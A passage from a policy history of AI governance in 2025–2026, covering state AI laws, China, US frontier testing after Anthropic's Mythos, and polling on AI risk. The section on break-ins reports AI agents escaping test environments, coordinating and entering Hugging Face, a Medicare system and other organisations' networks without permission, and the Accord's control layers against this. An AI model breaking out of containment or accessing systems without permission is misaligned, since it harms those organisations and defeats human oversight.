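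The result was much weaker than SB 1047. Wiener left out the requirement that developers be able to shut a model down and the power to sue companies over catastrophic harm. In September he also dropped a requirement for outside audits starting in 2030 and reduced what smaller developers had to disclose. The attorney general can seek at most $1 million per violation, which is less than a day's revenue for the largest developers.

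### New York's RAISE Act

Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the RAISE Act in March 2025, after the retreat had begun. Legislators passed it that June by large majorities. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that brought it much closer to SB 53. She signed it in December on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and they did so in early 2026.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | RAISE Act as amended |
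|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties fall on | Developers with over $500 million in revenue | Developers that have spent over $100 million on training | Developers with over $500 million in revenue |
| Limit on release | None | No release if it creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | None |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million for repeats | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats |
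| In force | January 2026 | Never | January 2027 |

New York's law dropped its ban on releasing dangerous models, the only provision in any of these American laws that could have kept a model off the market. The law kept the faster reporting requirement, and Hochul secured a new office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

Hochul signed about a week after Trump's executive order against state AI laws, so signing carried some political risk, though it may have been popular for a Democratic governor. Newsom had a similar incentive. The legislators' work is better evidence of sincere concern, because Bores, Gounardes and Wiener spent months on bills about catastrophic harm when neither national party was campaigning on it. But it is evidence about state politicians, not about the federal officials who had taken up the subject in 2023.

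### China

Chinese officials were already talking about keeping AI under control before the retreat. In October 2023 Xi Jinping launched a Global AI Governance Initiative that called for AI to remain under human control, and two weeks later China signed the Bletchley Declaration. The party leadership called for a system of AI safety oversight in July 2024. That September a national standards committee published a framework that did not rule out that a future AI could copy itself, acquire resources and seek power over people. In April 2025, two months after the Paris summit, Xi told the Politburo that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay warning that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence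 explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted on the forum LessWrong, called its language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

China's binding rules on AI have lagged behind its language about the risks. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to monitoring AI risks but does not give frontier developers detailed duties like those in Article 55. China's economic planning agency said on 3 November 2026 that it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of a system, according to the news site ifeng. Chinese officials were not simply following a Western fashion, since their language grew stronger while the American and British governments were toning theirs down. It is less certain what Chinese officials mean by this language.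 "Controllable" AI, a standard phrase in Chinese policy, can mean AI that stays within the party's political limits or AI that does not escape its operators, but the *Qiushi* essay's reference to human survival fits only the second meaning.

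## The US return to testing frontier models in 2026

In 2026 the Trump administration, which had ended Biden's reporting requirement on its first day in office, began asking developers to hand over their most advanced models for testing. A change of officials explains this shift less easily than it explains the repeal, because the president and most of his senior officials were the same as in 2025. The main exception was David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI adviser. He gave up that post in late March, about two weeks before the event that started the shift, but continued to influence policy from outside.

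### Anthropic's limited release of Mythos

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, but did not make it generally available. *Project Glasswing* (2026) introduced an Anthropic programme of the same name for securing critical software, which let members such as Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco use Mythos to look for flaws in their own products. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026), Anthropic warned that a general release might enable cyberattacks before software makers had tested their defences.

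Anthropic attributed Mythos's hacking ability to its programming ability, since a model that can understand and change complex software can also find its weak points. Mythos had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that a program's makers do not know about. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, noted that every major operating system and web browser had some, and thought the restriction sounded necessary. Anthropic wrote in a later update, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, that a wider release would need much stronger safeguards than any developer had yet built.

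No law required Anthropic to hold the model back or tell the government about it, but Anthropic shared the model with the government anyway. Biden's reporting requirement would probably have covered the model if it had remained in force.

The administration also had reasons to distrust Anthropic. In February the Pentagon had labelled it a "supply chain risk" because it refused to drop contract terms limiting the use of Claude for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge found the label an unconstitutional abuse of power, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). But by early May the White House was looking for a way around its own ban on Anthropic so that agencies could use Mythos, as Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* reported. Officials probably wouldn't have done that if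 they thought Anthropic was exaggerating what the model could do.

### CAISI's agreements in May

On 5 May CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test their models before and after release. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reported that CAISI had renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit the Trump administration's priorities. Five of the leading American developers had therefore voluntarily agreed to pre-release testing.

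The 2026 testing expanded work that had never stopped. Goldman's *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* (2026) reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, some on advanced models that companies had not released. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), people had expected the renamed institute to turn from safety to acceleration, but it kept testing, including an evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Hardly anyone outside the field paid attention to that work in 2025, so it is fairly good evidence that some officials took the danger seriously.

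But CAISI was not in a strong position. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, had lost his job as director after four days, and unnamed officials told reporters that nobody had informed them of his appointment. Chris Fall, who had worked at the Energy Department in Trump's first term, replaced him. In January Congress had approved up to $10 million to expand CAISI, much less than the British institute's yearly budget. The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, considered CAISI underfunded compared with its peers abroad. CIO Dive noticed that NIST had taken down its announcement of the May agreements without explanation.

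### The order Trump declined to sign

White House officials were meanwhile drafting an executive order. The national cyber director's office had discussed Mythos with technology companies and trade groups around the end of April. It was also working on a plan for the Pentagon to test models that federal, state and local governments use. One of Axios' sources said work on the plan had begun before Mythos appeared.

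On 6 May Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, told Fox Business that future models should reach the public only after being proven safe, "just like an FDA drug". The comparison implied licensing, because a drug company cannot sell a medicine until the Food and Drug Administration approves it. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, rebuked him on social media, writing that Trump was not in the business of "picking winners and losers".

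The draft was milder than Hassett's remark, letting companies choose whether to give national security agencies their most advanced models up to 90 days before release. Kahn (2026) reported in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that officials from several departments had negotiated over the wording for weeks, and that Anthropic and OpenAI supported the draft. Trump planned to sign it on 21 May with technology executives present, but called off the signing that morning while some of them were still on their way to Washington.

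Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had all spoken to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Earlier that week Sacks had attended briefings on the order and reportedly indicated that he would not oppose it. According to Kahn's summary of Politico's reporting, Sacks then told Trump that the voluntary tests would work as a licence in practice and that a later administration could easily make them compulsory. Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order* reported that the lobbying succeeded because it appealed to officials at the National Economic Council and staff in Vance's office.

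Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to endanger America's lead over China. A source quoted in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) said that Trump "just hates regulation" and that the order was "just something doomers wanted". The other reported objections concerned delay, China and what a future president might do with the tests. None of the people who called Trump seems to have argued that Mythos was harmless.

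That week Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, and more than 60 other Trump supporters had pressed him from the other side, signing an open letter that urged him to test and approve powerful models before their release. Officials who wanted tests disagreed mainly over who should run them. The Commerce Department wanted to keep the lead through CAISI, the intelligence agencies wanted the job for themselves, and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, had been leading much of the response to Mythos.

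### The order of 2 June

Twelve days later Trump signed Order 14409. Its text is nearly identical to a draft that Politico had published on 22 May, according to Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026). BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) finds two notable differences. The signed order gives the government 30 days for testing instead of 90, although some people in the industry had wanted 14, and it adds the commerce secretary to the officials to consult. The telephone calls therefore shortened the testing period but did not stop the scheme.

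The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave officials 60 days to set it up. It was to work in four steps:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA develop a classified set of tests for a model's hacking ability, and a threshold above which it counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development counts. The NSA's director decides.
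3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together, so that they can use the model to strengthen critical infrastructure before others get it.

Under the text, the government could have a model up to 30 days before its release to partners, not up to 30 days before its public release, as some press accounts said. If a developer released a model to power companies and hospitals on 1 October and to the public on 1 December, the government could have it from 1 September, three months before the public.

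The order also states that nothing in its testing section authorises mandatory licensing or approval before release. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* reported that Sacks and Ryan Baasch, Hassett's deputy, had pushed for that wording. It also reported that Sacks had secured the shorter window and kept the scheme voluntary when others wanted it compulsory. Baasch's role suggests that Hassett's comparison with drugs was a personal view, or at least one his own council did not share.

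Supporters and critics agreed that the administration had changed course. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, called the order a "course correction" that could not undo "the years wasted" on dismantling cyber defences. The Brennan Center, a liberal legal institute, pointed out that the administration had cut CISA's staff by a third, and asked what would happen if the 30 days ran out before the testers had finished or while they still disagreed with the developer. Under a voluntary scheme, the company could apparently go ahead.

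### Secrecy, and one compulsory measure

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations while the government implemented the order. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the report, CAISI would continue testing internally, but some officials complained that the order gave its work to a new group.

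The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Ted Budd's office shows that not all Republicans in Congress approved of restricting what CAISI published. On 26 June, Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much as possible, arguing that its reports helped outside researchers and warned American businesses about flaws in Chinese models. The restriction was either short or incomplete, because CAISI and the British institute published their joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July.

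The new testing framework was even more secret. The officials finished it by 4 August, close to the 60-day deadline, and went over it with invited companies that day. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House did not intend to publish it, so companies outside the process and allied governments could only guess at the rules.

The secrecy makes official motives harder to judge, but it gives some support to the view that officials were worried, because politicians who wanted credit for responding to a scare would have had reason to publicize their work. It also means that outsiders cannot check how many models the agencies have tested under the framework, or how well.

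The most forceful action of the year came outside the framework. On 12 June the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which had run Biden's reporting scheme, used its export-control powers to tell Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the public version with additional safeguards. Another company had apparently warned the bureau that adversaries might get around the models' limits on finding software flaws. The ban was temporary, but it kept a frontier model from a large group of customers, which section 4.2 of Biden's order could not have done. The administration had just disclaimed licensing, yet it showed that it could restrict a model overnight without a published test or threshold.

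The White House had earlier stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos. Kahn reported that it did not examine OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as closely, although OpenAI and the British institute had found that model almost as capable. The difference may reflect the details of the two release plans or the quarrel with Anthropic. Rumman Chowdhury, a former American science envoy for AI, had told Goldman in May that she feared evaluations would become "another political tool that the administration wants to own and wield".

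### The break-ins and the "hoax"

In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been in contact, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic eventually disclosed four cases in which Claude models had reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta disclosed an incident in early August, and OpenAI disclosed another in which a model got into an Australian Medicare system.

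With Mythos, officials feared what a criminal or a hostile state might do with a model. But nobody had told the agents in the break-ins to attack those organisations, so these were small examples of loss of control, a risk that Trump's officials had left out of CAISI's tasks in 2025 and out of the June order.

Trump publicly denied the larger danger. On 14 September, two days after Amodei's call to slow down, he posted that "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad" was a hoax, and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president (ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026)). The same day he telephoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, during Huang's on-stage interview in Los Angeles and told the audience over the speaker that "the robots will not be taking over". Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, observed that Trump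 had put the warnings on the same list as the Russia investigation and climate change.

Trump's posts followed similar attacks by his Silicon Valley allies. Sacks had blamed a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that he said included former Biden officials. The week before the posts, he and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the latest warnings were a coordinated "psyop" (psychological operation) timed for the elections.

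Trump's posts fit his June order better than they seem to. He called an AI takeover a hoax, but he also boasted that his administration had stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things, which implies that a model could do harm. Vance took a similar position two weeks later, when he dismissed Skynet but worried about hackers. Trump went further in dismissing loss of control than anyone in the administration had in 2025, when officials mostly didn't mention it. He gave no evidence for his view, and that summer's break-ins were evidence against it.

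### The Accord and its deadlines

On 25 September, in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, Gold (2026) described Trump and his allies as isolated in insisting that governments should set no ground rules, and contrasted Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" with Xi Jinping's position. Four days later Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI and the president of OpenAI. "Super Intelligence" was his new name for AI in general, and that day he ordered federal agencies to use it.

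The companies agreed to four layers of control over frontier models:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that keep it from hacking or entering systems "in unintended ways";
- a separate internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- a committee of independent board members that receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

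Under the Accord, if a company's agents break out of a test and into a supplier's network, the internal controls should detect it, the checking team should ask why the barrier failed, and the auditor should find out whether both worked as they should. The board committee should then make sure the company repairs the barrier, but nobody involved has to tell the government or the supplier.

Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the pact "morally binding", compared it to a constitution and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Amodei signed it but called it only "a start". Sacks announced that the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety. The pact's text allows that laws or regulations may eventually follow, so Amodei and Sacks could both sincerely welcome it.

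On 3 December the White House added deadlines. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that the six companies agreed to form their safety teams and hire their auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Until those standards exist, an auditor can check only whether a company follows its own rules.

### Comparison with Biden's order

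| | Order 14110 (2023) | Order 14409 (June 2026) | Accord (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Computing power used in training | Score on hacking tests; the NSA's director decides | Any frontier model the signatories train or use |
| Duty | Report training plans, security measures and test results | None; companies may offer up to 30 days' access | Four layers of control and audit, by promise |
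| Who tests | Companies, which share their results | The government | Companies and their auditors |
| Publicity | Threshold published; reports go to the government | Tests classified; framework unpublished | Text published; reports go to the board |
| Enforcement | Legal duty under the Defense Production Act | None, and licensing disclaimed | None beyond reputation |

Biden's order was legally stricter, but the 2026 measures are stronger in two respects. First, Biden's order told companies to report their own tests, while under Order 14409 the government examines the models. Biden's later security memorandum did ask the AI Safety Institute to test models, but that testing was also voluntary. Second, the 2026 trigger is based on a direct measure of a dangerous ability, while Biden's order used computing power as a stand-in.

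Measuring ability directly has drawbacks. A developer can calculate its computing power before training begins, whereas a test needs an existing model, so the government learns of the danger later. Computing power also rises with every kind of ability, while the hacking test covers only one. A model that gave expert help with pathogens but was mediocre at finding software flaws would fall outside the June order. And since the threshold is secret, developers and the public cannot tell whether officials have raised it to spare a favoured company. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts this secrecy with the public criteria in the EU's AI Act.

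Cyberattacks thus returned fully as an official concern. Biological and chemical weapons returned only in part. They had stayed in CAISI's tasks throughout the retreat, and the Accord lists them, but the June order does not mention them. Loss of control returned only as the promise to prevent unintended hacking and to monitor alignment. That promise fits what happened at Hugging Face but does not mention the danger that people could lose control of AI on a larger scale, which Biden's order had listed separately.

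### New evidence or a new scare

The case that evidence changed officials' minds rests on what Mythos demonstrated. Large-scale hacking by AI was still a forecast in 2023, but by April 2026 software makers had thousands of real flaws to repair. The commerce secretary had told CAISI in 2025 to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", and now that a company had demonstrated one, his colleagues could support testing without abandoning their earlier positions. Officials also persisted after the publicity turned against them. Trump's cancellation on 21 May gave them an easy excuse to drop the order, but he signed nearly the same text twelve days later, and the agencies then finished the framework in private.

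The rival explanation, a new burst of attention, also has good support. CAISI had been testing unreleased models for months before April, but the White House issued no order until Mythos was in the headlines. Each measure also matches the latest news. The news about Mythos concerned hacking, and the June order covers hacking but not biology, even though developers had been reporting higher biological risk since OpenAI's o1. The summer's news was about agents that broke into other people's systems, and the Accord includes a promise to prevent that. Officials who had reviewed frontier risk as a whole would probably have written broader measures.

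That pattern doesn't settle the matter, because the headlines reported the same events that officials had to assess. The plan for Pentagon testing would help if it predated Mythos, but only one anonymous source says it did. The events of September are more useful evidence. Loss of control was getting more attention than ever, and the attack on Hugging Face fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event much better than the release of ChatGPT did, since it harmed a particular organisation at a particular time. If attention alone drove policy, we would expect Trump to have demanded binding rules then, but he called the fear a hoax and accepted voluntary promises.

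Mythos seems to have shifted influence between two camps more than it changed anyone's beliefs. Security officials already thought frontier models could be dangerous, as the AI Action Plan had acknowledged in July 2025, and Mythos helped them prevail on hacking. Sacks and the economic advisers still opposed delay and licensing, and won on both. This is close to what the competition-first explanation predicts, which is that testing returns once the danger outweighs the disadvantage of waiting, but only as much as companies will accept. It is weak evidence of Trump's own beliefs, since his reported reasons in May were a dislike of regulation and the race with China. The standards due in January 2027 will be a further test of the explanation, particularly if AI is getting less news coverage by then.

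## What counts of speeches, news and polls show about attention to AI risk

In 2026 new evidence of danger and a new wave of headlines reached Washington at the same time, which made it hard to tell which had influenced officials. Measurements of attention over time would help, but few exist. According to *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), large-scale research on how people discuss AI "remains relatively small", and Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* calls comparable long-run opinion data on AI rare. The available figures cover legislators, newspapers, the American public, and the leaders of governments and companies. Attention did not rise and fall together across these groups.

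### Legislatures

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) found 1,889 mentions of "artificial intelligence" in the legislative records of 75 countries and territories in 2024, up 21.3% from 1,557 in 2023. It counts at most one mention per session, so a session with a long debate about AI adds no more to the total than one with a passing remark. Spain alone supplied 314 of the 2024 mentions, about a sixth, which suggests that the total depends partly on how parliaments organise and publish their sittings. In the United States, mentions in congressional committee reports rose by 83.8% between the Congress of 2021–22 and that of 2023–24, to 136.

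Legislators were therefore talking about AI more at the end of 2024 than at the time of Bletchley. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) no longer includes this series, so it can't be followed into 2025. The new edition instead counts the witnesses at congressional hearings on AI. There were 18 in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025. Congress heard somewhat fewer witnesses in 2025 than at the peak, but still more than five times as many as before ChatGPT. Industry's share of the witnesses also rose from 27% in the Congress of 2023–24 to 37% in the next one, while universities' share fell from 25% to 15%.

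### AI as a whole and severe risk

None of these counts separates frontier risk from other things a legislator might say about AI, such as that hospitals should use more of it. Total attention to AI can grow while the share that goes to severe risk shrinks, as it did in US government documents.

Stanford HAI counts the rules, orders and similar documents in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, that contain the phrase "artificial intelligence". There were 25 in 2023 and 59 in 2024, and the 2026 edition gives 58 for 2025. By this measure, official attention to AI more than doubled between the turn and the retreat. But only one of the 2023 documents, Biden's order, required frontier developers to report on severe risks, and none of the 2025 documents did. Biden's order and the Trump order that replaced it in January 2025 each added one to the total.

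| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal documents on AI | 25 | 58 |
| Of these, requiring reports on severe risks | 1 | 0 |
| Share | 4% | 0% |

A legal duty to report is a narrow test, and some of the other documents may have dealt with severe risk in passing. But the seven from 2025 that Stanford HAI describes concern exports, personal data, data centres, schools, state laws and barriers to innovation, and none is mainly about what a dangerous model might do. The total shows that Washington never lost interest in AI, but not whether that interest moved away from frontier risk.

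### Newspapers and searches

No published series seems to track press coverage of severe AI risk through the whole period. The closest studies end too early or measure coverage only once.

*Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) sorted Swedish press articles on AI by the kind of risk they argued about. It counted racial bias in police face recognition as a short-term risk, and the claim that AI companies were playing Russian roulette with humanity as a long-term one. The number of articles rose sharply from January 2023. Articles about short-term risk increased most steeply and those about long-term risk more modestly, but most articles made no argument about risk. So even in the year of the turn, most Swedish coverage of AI was not about catastrophe. Because the study appeared in 2024, it cannot show whether coverage of long-term risk later fell.

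The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* (2025) reports that talk of AI catastrophe did not distract people from harms already under way in a study by political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi. They were testing the opposite of the worry that attention to present harms displaces attention to severe risk. Still, the two kinds of concern can apparently grow together, so a politician who turned to bias or jobs in 2025 did not need to drop bioweapons.

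The best-known British figure comes from a University of Nottingham blog. On 8 June 2023 its writer searched Nexis, a newspaper database, and found over 2,000 articles that mentioned both AI and "existential risk". Many papers that day were reporting a warning from an adviser to Sunak that AI might be able to kill many people within two years. Without a repeat of the same search in, say, June 2025, the figure can't show how coverage changed. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a longer study, of the New York Times, the Dutch De Volkskrant and the Brazilian Folha de S.Paulo, but it ends in September 2023, before the Bletchley summit.

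Search data are even more limited. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, cites Google Trends as showing that American searches for "AI race" rose significantly after ChatGPT came out. He gives no numbers, and searches for that phrase reflect interest in competition rather than risk. Monthly Google Trends data through 2025 for "AI extinction" or "AI safety" would be useful.

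### The same question, six times

Polls offer the best evidence because YouGov asked the same question repeatedly. On 3 April 2023, it asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI might wipe out humanity (*How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI*, 2023). It asked again at least five times over the next 27 months.

| Date | Very or somewhat concerned | Around the same time |
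|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% | Open letter calls for a pause in AI development |
| November 2023 | 43% | Bletchley summit |
| March 2024 | 39% | California considers SB 1047 |
| December 2024 | 36% | Trump has just won the election |
| March 2025 | 37% | Paris summit the month before |
| June 2025 | 43% | US institute loses "safety" from its name |

Americans' concern about extinction fell by ten points in twenty months, then regained most of that in six months. YouGov (2025) put the margin of error for its June 2025 survey of 1,112 people at about four points, so the drop is too large to be chance, but the rise since March is barely large enough to rule chance out. The earliest readings came from very short polls and the later ones from longer surveys of adult citizens, which may account for a point or two of the change.

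Public concern began to fall while governments were still expanding their work on frontier risk, and it began to recover while they were cutting back. About 43% of Americans were concerned in December 2023, when Trump first promised to cancel Biden's order, and again in June 2025, when Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute. The repeal of the order and the Paris summit came when concern was lowest, which fits the explanation that attention faded, but Trump's promise and the renaming do not fit it.

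The public also grew more hostile to AI in general during the retreat. In the same surveys, the share who expected AI's effects on society to be negative rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) shows a flatter trend in the share of adults who are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life: 38% in 2022, 52% in 2023, 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 52% in 2026. Almost all the change came in the year ChatGPT spread, and the share barely changed as governments retreated. Among adults under 30, however, it rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026.

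Concern about losing one's own job followed a different course. In Quinnipiac University (2026), the share of workers who were very or somewhat concerned that AI might make their jobs obsolete was 24% in May 2023, 21% in April 2025 and 30% in March 2026. Gallup (2026) found that the share of Americans who trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly rose for two years to 31% in 2025, then fell to 27% in 2026, still higher than in 2023 or 2024. These series suggest that the public became slightly less worried about AI in general in the two years after Bletchley. Some of the fall in concern about extinction may reflect that general change rather than a changed view of extinction.

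YouGov's comparable readings end in June 2025, so they miss the most interesting period, which includes Mythos and the attack on Hugging Face. In early 2026 YouGov found 41% concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, but some respondents could have been thinking of nuclear weapons, so the figure does not belong in the table.

### Concern without priority

"Concerned" is ambiguous in these polls. Respondents may choose it because they think extinction is likely, or because they think it has a one-in-a-thousand chance but would be terrible. The answers also do not measure salience.

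Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters conducted between 29 May and 3 June 2026. In it, 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. Twenty-five percent of all voters, or about nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, left AI off their list.

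Over a third of voters worried about frontier risk, but very few treated it as a priority, so a politician who dropped the issue in 2025 lost little with voters. Jain's colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs feared that only a crisis would make people rank it higher. The poll came after Mythos, which had frightened software makers and officials but had not hurt anybody most voters knew.

Americans ranked AI in the middle of the list of possible causes of human extinction in both 2023 and 2025. In April 2023 YouGov found that at least four other causes worried more Americans than AI did. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from August of that year, let people pick up to three likely causes, and AI came fifth with 16%, behind nuclear war (55%), climate change (34%), a pandemic (26%) and an asteroid (22%). The formats of the two polls differ too much to compare the percentages. In 2025 Republicans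 named AI somewhat more often than Democrats (18% to 12%), partly because more than half of the Democrats used one of their choices on climate change. Trump's officials were therefore not following a Republican public that thought AI was harmless.

All of these polls are American, so they can show only whether American officials had public opinion behind them. They do not measure what any official believed, and they cannot explain decisions in London or Paris.

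### The vocabulary of the G7

Kraus compared what the G7 has published on AI since 2016. In 2023, under Japan's presidency, its members drew up a code of conduct for developers that covers tests for biological threats and for models that copy themselves. The 2024 documents discuss risks alongside benefits. In June 2025 the leaders met in Canada and issued a Statement on AI for Prosperity, which by his count does not contain the word "safety". Their main worries in it are that AI will strain power grids and that some people will miss out on the technology.

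The word count is useful because it is easy to check. Stanford HAI's 2026 timeline describes a G7 declaration from the same week as a commitment to coordinate on "AI safety, risk management, and standards". That entry seems to refer to the same statement, and if it does, counting words is more reliable than summarizing from memory of the earlier texts.

But the comparison is not quite fair, because a code of conduct for developers is meant to warn them of what could go wrong, while a statement on prosperity is meant to praise growth. Their wording would probably differ even if nobody had changed their mind. The summit statements allow a fairer comparison. Ministers at Seoul gave safety six paragraphs, and the Paris signatories gave it one. Nobody seems to have published a systematic count for the whole series of summits or for parliamentary debates.

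Kraus's evidence suggests that the G7 has gone further than the "full circle" he describes, back to the enthusiasm of 2016 to 2018. In 2018 the leaders at least listed safety among the issues they would encourage industry to address. The absence of even that routine mention in 2025 looks more like avoidance than fading interest. Kraus's explanation is that some Republicans hear "AI safety" as a euphemism for left-wing social policy, and that other leaders wanted to calm relations with Trump. All seven governments have to accept a G7 text, so a single reluctant member can remove a word. The June 2025 statement is therefore evidence of what Washington would sign, but hardly of what the Japanese or Canadian governments thought.

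He reports a similar shift at NATO, which included a section on AI misuse in its 2024 strategy and in 2025 adopted a plan for buying new technology faster. The plan accepts more "acquisition and procedural" risk, which comes from skipping steps in a purchase. This is little evidence of whether NATO had become calmer about AI itself.

### The language of company leaders

Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, tried to measure changes in what the industry's most powerful people write. From 19 executives and investors, he chose the seven who had written most on the subject and selected two texts by each, dating from 2017 to 2025. He then labelled individual sentences and used the labels to score each text for faith in technology as the answer to social problems. A sentence that presents technology as the engine of progress adds two points, and one that acknowledges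 a risk subtracts one. The total is scaled to the text's length, so a 1,000-word essay with five sentences of the first kind and four of the second scores 6.

Five of the seven authors scored higher for optimism in their later text, and four of those five had also become more one-sided. The most extreme scores in both directions date from late 2023 onwards, so the writers' views were also diverging. The writers still admit risk in 13 of the 14 texts, always following it with some reassurance or remedy. The exception is Marc Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published in October 2023, the month Biden signed his executive order on AI.

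With two texts per author, the scores depend heavily on the occasion for each text. Amodei's first text is his address to the Bletchley summit about Anthropic's safety policy, and his second is a 2024 essay on the good that AI might do, so his score rose. The rise cannot have meant that he had stopped worrying, because two years later he was asking the whole industry to slow down. Sundar Pichai's later text was his contribution to the Paris summit. The scores therefore partly reflect the summit hosts' agendas.

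The scoring also does not isolate severe risk. Proposing a technical solution to a danger adds two points, so an author who warns that people could lose control of AI and recommends research on better monitoring scores as more devoted to technology than one who mentions neither. Pérez-Urbina cautions that the scores are not objective measures of anyone's beliefs, and that two texts by one person may differ because they address different audiences. Apart from the scores, he found that 18 of the 19 executives and investors did not sign the March 2023 letter calling for a pause. This shows how little the industry was prepared to give up even when attention to AI's dangers was near its height, though a person can take the danger seriously and still refuse to halt their own company.

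## Pandemic preparedness after COVID-19

Governments sometimes cut their preparations for a danger that is widely accepted as real, so the retreat from frontier-risk framing by 2025 does not by itself show that officials' fears in 2023 were insincere. Pandemic policy is an example. Hardly anyone disputes that COVID-19 was dangerous. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimated that 14.9 million more people died in 2020 and 2021 than would have died without the pandemic. Governments promised to be ready for the next one, but within five years several of them had cut much of the money and staff they had set aside for it.

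### Panic and neglect

Public health specialists describe pandemic preparedness as a cycle of panic and neglect. During an outbreak, governments find money within weeks and set up emergency teams. Afterwards they spend the money on something else and disband the teams, so they start almost from nothing when the next outbreak comes.

The phrase "panic and neglect" is older than COVID-19, and the World Bank did much to spread it after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. In May 2017 the bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, said, "We must finally break the cycle of panic and ...", in remarks that PreventionWeb reprinted. That month the International Working Group on Financing Preparedness, chaired by Peter Sands, then at Harvard, published *From Panic and Neglect to Investing in Health Security* (2017). The report made 12 recommendations for financing preparedness and found that most countries were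 not ready, according to the World Bank's *After Ebola and Zika, Most Countries Still Not Prepared for a Pandemic* (2017).

In September 2019 a report for the United Nations warned clearly of a "very real threat" of an airborne pandemic that could wipe out almost 5% of the world economy. Abhas Jha, a disaster specialist, recalled the report a few months later. By then the director-general of the WHO, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, was telling the Munich Security Conference that the world had lived with panic and neglect for too long. Jha added that people who work on disasters call this habit NIMTOF, for "not in my term of office".

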